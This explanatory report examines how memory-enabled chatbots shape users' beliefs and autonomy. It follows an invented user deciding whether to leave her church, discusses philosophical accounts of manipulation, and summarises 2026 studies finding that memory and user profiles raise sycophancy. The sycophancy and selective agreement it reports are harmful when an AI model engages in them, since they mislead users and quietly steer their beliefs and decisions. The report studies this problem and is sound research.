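# How long, personalised conversations with AI affect autonomy, belief and free expression

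## What is sustained personalised AI dialogue, and what does the system remember?

Sustained personalised dialogue with AI is repeated conversation, over weeks or months, between a person and a chatbot that adapts its replies to what it has stored or inferred about that person. The chatbot may be a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a companionship product such as Replika. People use these systems to draft emails and plan meals, and many also talk to them about quarrels, doubts and decisions. An adviser who has heard such things for months can give better advice than a stranger, but also has more ways to steer the person. Psychologists, computer scientists, human rights lawyers and political theorists are therefore asking how these conversations affect people's ability to judge and decide, their beliefs, their freedom of conscience and what they are willing to say.

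### How many people confide in chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, conducted before a trial, with a sample that mirrored the census. Of these adults, 33% said they had used an AI system for company, social contact or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who had, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship.

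The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted in December 2025. It found that 31% of regular users sought personal and emotional support from language models, including talking through problems and asking for help with decisions. A quarter used them for meaningful conversation at least occasionally. The 31% is a share of regular users, while the 33% in the trial sample is a share of all adults, so the two numbers agree less closely than they seem to.

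The best source on children's use is a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, of 2,004 people aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53% named schoolwork as a purpose and 9% named company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 64% of adults use chatbots and 35% of child users talk to one daily, but it applies the 81% figure to ages 11 to 17. Alongside the survey, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions that, according to Children of the Digital Age, considers risks beyond individual harmful messages.

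All these figures count purposes and frequency. They leave open how many people talk to a system that keeps notes on them.

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) examined why people confide in chatbots. It followed 24 adults who already used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, collecting two weeks of diary entries, chat transcripts and interviews. All 24 mentioned the convenience of getting fast replies at any hour. Most also had fewer social and privacy worries than they would have with a person. Their trust grew partly from familiarity, which came from the chatbot's personalised replies. A small group of committed users cannot show how common this is, but their accounts suggest that personalisation affects how much people trust a chatbot as well as how useful they find it.

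### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of numerical settings (parameters) that were fixed during training. The model takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete.

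A model's context is the text it receives, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the newest message. The software feeds the conversation back in at every turn, so the chatbot can answer follow-up questions. The model's parameters do not change during the conversation. A new chat's context does not include the old conversation, and the model has no other record of it. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) compares a chatbot without memory of past chats to a brilliant intern who forgets everything after each meeting.

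In AI products, "memory" usually means stored text from or about earlier conversations, which the software adds to the context of later ones. Developers may also train a new model on users' chats, but this changes a general model and does not give it a reliable record of any one person. Personalisation is broader than memory and includes any adapting of replies to information about a user, whether that information comes from memory, a profile or inference during the chat.

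### From a remark to a changed answer

Ana, an invented user, has sung in her church's choir since childhood. For three months she talks to a chatbot while deciding whether to leave the church. In the first week she asks for help with an apology for missing choir practice. She adds that she argued with the pastor on Sunday, that she is no longer sure she believes any of it, and that she goes to church mostly for her mother's sake. The chatbot drafts the apology and mentions that doubts after a quarrel sometimes pass.

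The memory system now **extracts** notes. A language model instructed to pick out useful facts about the user reads the exchange and writes something like "Ana doubts her church's teaching and attends mainly for her mother." The note omits the quarrel and the chatbot's caution. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems and found that extraction tended to keep what the user had claimed and drop the context that corrected it. Extraction also shortens conversations drastically. On a set of moral dilemmas, one of the systems, Mem0, returned an average of 1.3 notes and 47 tokens from conversations of up to four turns a side.

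An AI system can save information from conversations without the user asking it to. ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in 2024, wrote notes only during a chat and relied on explicit cues from the user. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that goes through the chat history and compiles memory automatically.

Next the system **consolidates**, merging new notes with old ones and replacing those that have expired. OpenAI's example is a note that someone is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. Notes about beliefs are harder to update. If Ana writes in the third week that an evening service moved her to tears, the software may amend the first note, add a second beside it, or do neither, and each would leave a different record of her.

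**Storage** varies by product. Bensal and colleagues describe Mem0 as keeping short pieces of plain text. Zep stores a graph of linked memories, and MemOS adds details such as the period a note applies to.

When a new message comes in, the software **retrieves** stored notes related to it. A common method converts the message and every note into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and picks the notes nearest the message. The software then **inserts** these notes into the context. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, they appeared as a bulleted list before the question. The model computes its reply from the list and the question together, and nothing in the text marks a note as a passing remark unless the note includes a date or a qualification.

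In the eighth week, Ana asks where she might give £200 before Christmas. The software fetches the note about her doubts. The reply recommends two secular charities, one for homelessness and one medical, with sensible reasons for each. It leaves out her church's hardship fund, though she has given to it for years and a reply without the note might well have included it. Ana reads a helpful answer and cannot easily notice that the fund is missing, or connect its absence with something she typed two months earlier.

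### Semantic and emotional context

The note about Ana's doubts is an example of semantic context, which consists of facts, topics and stated beliefs. Emotional context consists of moods, conflicts and tone. Ana stated some of it herself when she mentioned the argument with the pastor. A system could also infer some, for instance that she turns bitter whenever the pastor comes up, or that she writes about leaving mostly after phone calls with her mother. It is much harder for her to dispute an inference she has never seen than to correct a statement she remembers making.

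Storing beliefs and moods separately can distort both. If the system records Ana's belief but not the mood in which she voiced it, the belief looks firmer than it was. A mood recorded without its occasion can be mistaken for a lasting trait, so that one angry Sunday becomes "resents her church". Tone also shapes replies without any stored memory, because the current conversation is always in the context.

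Developers' public documentation mostly covers semantic material. Anthropic says Claude remembers details such as a user's role, projects, people, places and communication preferences. OpenAI refers to relevant preferences and details. Neither company states on its help page whether its system records moods or tone. However, ChatGPT can draw on past chats as well as saved notes, and those chats include the words in which users expressed their moods.

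### What users can see and delete

Ana's remark alone could produce the note in ChatGPT, whereas in Claude she would first have to turn on a setting for sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves notes by topic during a chat and that memory is on by default for individual accounts. By default, however, Claude stores nothing about religious beliefs, health, politics and similar subjects. If a user turns on the setting for these topics, a notice appears each time Claude saves such an item, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* also explains. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes no comparable default and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

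Paying Claude users can also ask it to search their past chats, and Anthropic presents the exclusion of sensitive topics as a rule about memory, not search. If Ana asked, Claude might still find a conversation about church even if it had saved no note about it.

The two products also differ in what a user can inspect. Claude's settings list everything in memory by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each entry. ChatGPT shows a summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that may omit details. A list of sources may appear beneath a reply, but it may also omit some of what influenced the answer. If Ana's donation advice came from ChatGPT, she could look for the note that influenced it and not find it.

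Removing a detail usually takes more than one step:

- **Claude:** deleting a conversation leaves the notes made from it in place, so the user has to delete those separately.
- **ChatGPT:** the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which the detail came up, along with any file or connected app that contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes references to the detail rarer and erases nothing.
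- **Gemini:** users can save facts about themselves and refer back to earlier chats, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* sets out. For a detail that came from a connected app, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention it and also to disconnect the app, since either one could bring it back.

Claude and ChatGPT both offer temporary chats that create no memories. These help a person who knows beforehand that a conversation will turn private. Ana may not have known, because hers began with an apology to a choir.

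### Training on human approval, and sycophancy

Memory determines what a model has in front of it. How the model responds to that material depends on training, and part of the training rewards replies that people like. In the standard method, a model that has already learned to predict text writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. After many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts the raters' preferences. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

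1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two replies, A and B, have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Developers then adjust the chatbot's parameters so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The method teaches politeness and clarity, because raters value both. But if raters sometimes choose a pleasing wrong answer over an unwelcome right one, the chatbot will also learn to please. Kirk and colleagues add that this training typically relies on approval in brief, isolated interactions, while people go on to use the models for months. In Ana's case, a rater could judge a single reply, but nobody rates her three months of conversation as a whole.

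Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts do not warrant it. Bensal and colleagues describe it both as putting agreement ahead of correctness and as a preference for output that users are likely to rate highly. The first concerns behaviour and is easier to test. They take questions that a model answers correctly on its own and count how often it switches to the wrong option after being shown a user's mistaken view. By this measure, memory systems made sycophancy worse.

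Researchers have no agreed correct answer against which to check a chatbot's advice on whether Ana should leave her church. The chatbot can still be sycophantic, for example by calling her reasoning sound when it has heard only one side of a quarrel, but researchers would need another standard to show it.

### How studies measure an effect

People who confide in chatbots differ from people who do not. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, heavy AI users were eleven times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from AI. If such users also turn out to be lonelier, using the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely.

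A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning participants to treatments at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in both measured and unmeasured ways, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the treatment had an effect. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomised whether the model could draw on a participant's earlier chats.

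The team preregistered the trial, meaning it put its plan on record in advance. This matters most when a study measures many outcomes, because some will differ by chance and researchers could otherwise present those as what they had planned to test.

Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.35 to 9.45. A confidence interval is a range that expresses the uncertainty in an estimate. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. For helpfulness, the difference was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with a slight gain, a slight loss or no difference, but they fit poorly with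 a large effect in either direction.

Studies use different scales, so a five-point gap can be large on one and trivial on another. Researchers therefore often report an effect in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of answers. If answers typically spread by 25 points around their average, a five-point gap is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group. A shift of that size would be hard to spot in any one person but could still matter across millions of users.

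## When does influence on a person's thinking undermine their autonomy?

A trial can show that a chatbot changed people's beliefs but not whether the change was bad for them, because sound arguments and honest friends change beliefs too. Philosophers usually appeal to autonomy to distinguish harmful influence from harmless influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason one's own.

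Suppose that by the twelfth week Ana has decided to leave her church. She thinks its central teaching is false and, on reflection, is glad to have realised this. The transcripts show that the chatbot helped her sharpen her doubts when she wrote about them, but when she wrote about the evening service that had moved her to tears, it said that this was understandable and went back to her doubts. She has not noticed this pattern. The chatbot told her nothing false, and nobody at the company wanted her to leave.

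### Endorsing one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known account in a 1971 paper on free will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to move one to act. Frankfurt's example is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own", as quoted in Pomona College's course notes on the paper.

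Ana passes this test easily. She wants to leave and also wants to please her mother, but she wants the desire to leave to prevail. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls Frankfurt's account structural because it makes autonomy depend on how a person's attitudes fit together now. On this account, three months of selective agreement make no difference to Ana's autonomy if she approves of the result.

But her approval may have the same source as her doubts, for example if the chatbot also told her several times that she was finally thinking for herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of endorsement accounts argue that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as their everyday desires. Checking the second-order judgement against a third-order one doesn't solve this, because the third-order judgement could be tainted too, and so could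 any further judgement used to check it.

Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, tried to stop the regress by setting conditions on how a person reflects. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* calls them conditions of procedural independence. They require that psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning not obstruct the person's reflection. Dworkin put no limit on what people may then choose, even if they choose a life of obedience, so Ana could have been just as autonomous if she had stayed. But we can't use his account to judge whether her decision to leave was autonomous until we decide whether selective agreement is manipulation.

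### How the belief arose

John Christman, who built on both accounts, proposed in 1991 that autonomy depends on a desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. The lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
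3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman called the focus on desires too narrow and extended the test to values, character traits and other psychological states. *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy* (Quante, 2012) describes the account as also covering how people acquire beliefs. On this reading, the test applies to Ana's loss of faith.

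The test depends on how Ana would have reacted if someone had shown her the pattern in the transcripts while it was forming. She might not have minded, since she raised the doubts herself and the evening service had not answered them. If so, her belief is autonomous. But if she would have been dismayed that the chatbot never put the case for staying, and would have looked for it elsewhere, her belief fails the test. Frankfurt's account cannot distinguish the two cases, because she endorses the belief just as firmly in both.

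Christman acknowledged that his test has a weakness, because irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done. Ana might react differently to the transcripts after a quarrel with the pastor than after a carol service. He also pointed out that people can value a trait but dislike how they acquired it, as someone may love playing the piano but hate the way they learned. Ana could likewise object to what the chatbot did but keep her conclusion. In a 2009 version of the test, Christman asks whether a person who reflected without distortion on how a trait arose would feel alienated from the trait, meaning unable to accept it as part of their life story. Under this version, Ana can be annoyed about the process and the belief can still count as her own.

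In relational accounts, autonomy depends on a person's relationships as well as their own mind. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, argue that people become who they are through parents, friends, colleagues and others, so their decisions are bound up with those relationships. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy now see no necessary conflict between such ties and deciding one's own course. On the relational view, Ana's autonomy depends on whether she still has people with whom she can test her thinking and whether she trusts her own judgement. If she has stopped talking to her friends in the choir and no longer decides anything without asking the chatbot, she has lost autonomy even if her conclusion is a good one.

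Some relational theorists go further and say that a person is not autonomous while others constrain how she forms her desires and plans, even if she chose those constraints. This could apply to the church as well as the chatbot. If the pastor decided what members may read, Ana would have lacked autonomy as a believer, however sincere she was. Critics object that such a theory grants autonomy only to people whose way of life the theorist approves of. A nun who freely takes a vow of obedience is a hard case for the theory, because it implies that she is not autonomous.

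### What counts as manipulation

Dworkin's account needs a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have several. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) notes that they usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but disagree about how to define the forms of influence between those two.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They stress secrecy because people can allow for an influence they can see. If Ana knows that her mother wants her to stay, she can take this into account when her mother praises the new curate.

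The influence on Ana was hidden in this sense, because to detect it she would have had to reread three months of conversation and compare the chatbot's replies with others it never wrote. It may also have worked through a vulnerability, her anger after the quarrel. But the case as it stands does not fit the definition, because nobody intended the influence. It would fit if the company had designed the chatbot to feed users' doubts because doubtful people talk for longer.

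Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. The guilt trip is obvious, and she cancels the visit. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment. A notice that a chatbot tends to agree with its users would make its influence less hidden, but if Klenk is right, that influence could still be manipulative and still work.

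Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as the attempt to move someone's beliefs, attention or emotions away from their ideals, as the manipulator understands them. A belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, attention if it dwells on what matters less, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The part about attention describes Ana well, since her conversations kept returning to one quarrel and passed over years of friendship in the choir, but nobody attempted to bring this about. Other philosophers apply an objective standard instead of the influencer's own. Under that standard, though, whether Ana's beliefs were manipulated would depend on whether her church's teaching is true.

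Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a different objection, using the case of a politician who does not care about the environment but wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. The voters reason well and do not fall short of any ideal, yet Klenk thinks the politician manipulates them. On his account, influence is manipulative when the influencer does not choose the method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because carelessness suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

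Klenk's account fits Ana's chatbot best, though not perfectly. If raters favour a validating reply because they enjoy it, training selects it for something other than the reasons it reveals. But raters also like informative replies, so training also selects, to some extent, for replies that reveal reasons. Researchers could measure that extent by varying a user's evident wishes while keeping the facts the same, and checking how much the replies change.

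The account also risks counting harmless influence as manipulation. A friend who hugs Ana after a bad Sunday is not trying to reveal reasons to her, but few people would call the hug manipulative.

### Influence that nobody intended

People can manipulate others without consciously meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and it seems plausible that this is their purpose, although Joan has no such conscious aim. But Joan has a mind that could contain an unconscious motive, and it is far from clear that a language model has anything similar.

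The same entry describes hypothetical software that tries out variations of a platform and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour. It might end up with methods that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. One could argue that the software manipulates no one because manipulation requires intent. One could also drop that requirement, call the influence "manipulation-like", or blame the designers for taking too little care. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers a useful category, influence that is neither accidental nor intended, and gives generative AI as an example. If training had rewarded agreement, the agreement Ana received was non-accidental in this sense.

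Looking to the designers is the most useful of these options for assigning responsibility, because they could have tested for the pattern and changed it. But this does not settle whether Ana lost any autonomy. Christman's second condition refers to factors that inhibit self-reflection, which can include exhaustion or months of hearing one side. Ana may therefore have lost some autonomy even though nobody manipulated her.

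Manipulation may also leave autonomy intact. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that it typically does, because victims still make their own choices. Her critics answer that people who choose based on false information are less able to achieve their own goals. This objection works well for lies but less well for Ana, who heard nothing false but heard only one side of the case.

The one-sided origin of her belief matters less if the belief survives hearing the other side. But hearing an opposing view in the third week would have helped her more than a fair account of the other side in the thirteenth. By then she would be judging the case for staying by standards that the same three months had helped to form, and she may already have left the choir and hurt her mother.

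### Friends, teachers and clergy

Ana's faith was also shaped by one-sided influence. Her mother, her pastor and the choir encouraged it from childhood, and presumably none of them gave her a balanced account of atheism. If selective agreement made her doubt less autonomous, it seems to have made her earlier faith less autonomous too. Buss adds that manipulation and deception are pervasive in human life and often benign, and gives courtship as an example.

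This objection defeats any theory that requires autonomous people to think free of influence, because hardly anyone would qualify and a usable notion of autonomy has to cover most adults. It does not defeat Christman's theory, since his test applies to Ana's upbringing as well, and both may fail it. The fact that everyone is influenced also does not excuse every influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the analogy of a passenger on a crowded train who cannot avoid bumping into people and uses this as cover to shove a rival out of the door.

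The objection does require anyone who thinks chatbots are worse than people to explain why. Critics most often mention how much the systems know. Susser and colleagues argue that digital profiles expose each person's fears and hopes, and that interfaces can adapt to them in real time. Yet Ana's mother knows far more about her than a list of stored notes could hold. The difference is that Ana knows what her mother believes and hopes for, and can discount her advice accordingly, but knows much less about what the chatbot has stored and what its training rewarded. Clearer displays of what the chatbot has stored would narrow this gap but not close it.

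The difference in availability between a chatbot and a friend is one of degree. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that people valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgemental, and for placing no burden on anyone. A friend goes to bed or asks to talk about something else, which gives a person time for second thoughts and for other people's opinions. Constant availability does not steer anyone by itself, since a diary is always available too, but it increases the effect of any slant in the replies.

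A chatbot also has no life of its own and nothing at stake. Schiller and colleagues observe that a human assistant has their own position and context, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to the user's position and context. In one respect this favours the chatbot, which would lose nothing if Ana left, while the pastor would lose a singer. But people with lives of their own also push back. A friend from the choir might tell Ana that she is being unfair, partly because the friend saw the quarrel that Sunday and would have to sing without her. The chatbot has only Ana's version. Of the proposed differences, this one bears most directly on selective agreement.

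Commercial design is harder to assess in general. A church also gains when people stay and give money, so an interest in keeping people is not new. But a company can measure how users respond and adjust the product for all of them at once, without anyone considering what would be good for Ana. It can also change or withdraw a system that people have come to depend on. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, mentions users who feel loss or grief after a software update. How much the commercial motive matters depends on what a given company optimises for. A company has a better incentive when people keep subscribing because the advice is good than when they do so because they cannot bear to stop.

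The number of people who use the chatbot doesn't affect Ana's own autonomy, since her conversations would have been the same if she had been its only user. It does matter for society, because a slight slant in one model reaches millions of people, while the slants of many thousands of pastors partly cancel out.

### Conversation that strengthens autonomy

People seldom reach their considered views entirely alone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that they can gain critical distance from their basic values by themselves or in dialogue with others. Everyone Ana might have talked to had an interest in the outcome. It is hard to examine a doubt you have never been able to voice, and a chatbot let her say "I'm not sure I believe this" for the first time without hurting anyone.

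Huang and colleagues found Reddit users doing much the same. They used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations and to reflect on moral and spiritual questions, which the researchers connect with a psychological need for autonomy. The posts come from people who chose to write about their experience, so they show that the practice exists and that some people value it, but not whether those people judge better afterwards. The researchers also warn of emotional dependency and of AI systems replacing moral or spiritual authorities.

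A chatbot that helped Ana reason would have behaved differently in small ways. It might have asked in the first week whether she was angry with the pastor or had stopped believing in God, since the two call for different decisions. It could have explained why thoughtful believers stay in churches that disappoint them, and asked what her tears at the evening service had meant to her. A fair sign of success would be that she could later explain her decision to her mother in her own words, without consulting the chatbot. Klenk warns that regular reliance on persuasive systems may instead weaken people's capacity for independent judgement.

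Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues propose a standard for systems of this kind in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). AI alignment usually means making a system act in accordance with people's goals and values. Kirk and colleagues argue that these goals and values change over a long relationship, partly under the system's influence, so a developer cannot treat them as fixed. Socioaffective alignment concerns how a system behaves within the social and psychological setting that it and the user create together. The paper identifies tensions within the user between immediate and long-term well-being, between openness to influence and autonomy, and between AI companionship and ties to other people. Their standard is whether a system supports basic psychological needs, including autonomy, competence and relatedness.

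This describes Ana's situation better than a rule that the chatbot should give her what she wants. In the first week she wanted an apology for the choir, and by the twelfth she wanted support for leaving. The one-sided record built up because the chatbot served each wish as it came. But a chatbot that acted on its own idea of her long-term good could still manipulate her, since, as Klenk points out, influence with a benign purpose can use manipulative means. It is safer for the chatbot to leave the decision to Ana and help her think it through, by raising what she has left out, reminding her of what she said in other moods, and suggesting that she talk to someone who stayed and someone who left.

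## Does a chatbot that remembers its user agree with the user more?

A chatbot could use what it remembers about a user to raise points they have left out, or to tell them what they already think. Most tests published in 2026 found that models agree with a user more when they have information about that user. The increase ranges from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the model, the question and the form in which the model receives the information.

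### Agreeing with users and sharing their outlook

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's positive self-image. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, which can occur even if the reply endorses nothing the user said. If Ana asks whether she was unfair to the pastor and the chatbot finds no fault with her, that may be agreement sycophancy. If she asks why church attendance has fallen and the answer reads as though it was written by someone who had left the church, that may be perspective sycophancy.

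For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one. Each student had a single continuous conversation, with 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave these histories to five models, followed by a question about a personal conflict. The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in all ten the forum had decided that the poster did. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

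The models answered with no context, with a student's full history, or with a memory profile that a model had condensed from that history. The table shows how often replies found no fault with the user and the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
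| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Two other results are consistent with this. Agreement did not depend significantly on how accurately a model could describe the student's personality. Conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student, also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

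To measure perspective sycophancy, the students rated how closely short explanations of government policies matched their own politics, on a four-point scale. Adding their history made no significant difference on average, but the explanations moved towards a student's views when the model had inferred those views correctly. The ratings differed by a quarter to half a point between a model with no understanding of the student's politics and one with a very accurate understanding. Ana has told her chatbot what she believes, so it would not need to infer her views.

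### What a memory system keeps

Bensal and colleagues tested commercial memory systems with 598 questions in science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, a language model invented a user with a plausible misconception. Two models then acted out a conversation in which the user defended the misconception and the assistant politely corrected it. In one conversation, the user insisted that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, when it pairs with thymine. The researchers stored each conversation in a memory system, then gave a model the original question and the notes the system retrieved. In a comparison run, the model received the full transcript instead of the notes.

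On the science and medical questions, models given the transcript switched to the user's error on 1.5% to 5.7% of the questions they had got right unaided. With memory systems the range was 2.8% to 14.4%. The moral dilemmas produced far larger increases:

| Model | Full transcript | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
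| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

Some of these switches may be sensible personalisation. In one dilemma, a school bully demands lunch money. The approved answer is to stand up to him, and the "wrong" answer is to leave the room. The question asks what "the user" should do, so a model with a note that the user prefers to avoid confrontation could reasonably recommend leaving. But models changed far fewer answers when given the transcript, which contains the same preference. The transcript also contains the assistant's objections, which the notes often omit.

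Further runs support this explanation. When the assistant in the stored conversation firmly contradicted the user instead of agreeing, Zep's rate on the dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. The rate for Mem0, which mainly records what users say, barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When users admitted their mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. People who are thinking something over rarely retract a view so explicitly. Ana's tears at the evening service were evidence against her doubts, but she never wrote that the doubts were wrong.

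*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on a wider range of tasks. In some tasks, the memory should not influence the answer. For example, a user's fondness for a city should not affect which city the model names as the capital, and a user's taste for concise writing should not lead the model to cut required details from a team report. In other tasks, the model should use a remembered preference or notice that the user has since changed it.

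On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and 56% to 63% correctly with the memory systems. The share of answers that matched the user's mistaken belief rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. Giving the model the full transcript helped little here, with 62% correct and 33% matching the mistake. This result probably differs from the earlier benchmark because the transcripts contained different things. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant agree with the user's moral view instead of correcting it, the switching rate with the full transcript rose from 6.1% to 15.5%. A complete record therefore helps most if it contains disagreement with the user. If a chatbot has spent weeks validating Ana's doubts, giving the model the full transcript may do little to correct the slant.

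Even when the software finds the right memory, the model may not use it well. In the task with changed preferences, a system called A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 99% of cases, but the small model Qwen3-8B then answered correctly only 24% of the time. Software that kept a note on Ana's doubts and another on the evening service could still base its advice on the wrong one.

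### Profiles and personal conversation

Real conversation histories mix facts about the user with a lot of other text, so it is hard to tell which part causes the agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) varied these parts separately. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each meant to draw out agreement, and sent them to 14 models with different material before the message. They counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning replies that endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

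Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long personal conversation with no profile raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation was from a different invented user, while a long exchange about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, but chatbots with memory often place the notes they retrieve directly before the question.

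All 14 models agreed more when they had the matching profile, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The average increase is much smaller than the largest increases in the student study, perhaps because the students' profiles came with an instruction to personalise. Unrelated text raised agreement in one study and slightly lowered it in the other. The studies used different models and definitions of sycophancy, so it remains unclear whether a long context alone makes models more agreeable.

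The user's manner in the current message affected inappropriate agreement more than the profile did. Without personalisation, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it. Ana might get franker advice by asking what she has missed, whatever the notes contain.

### Do human raters reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for a preference for agreeable replies in three public collections of human ratings, the kind of data that developers use in training. In all three, raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap, as a share of all comparisons, was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five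 countries. The most common result in each collection was that both replies were equally agreeable.

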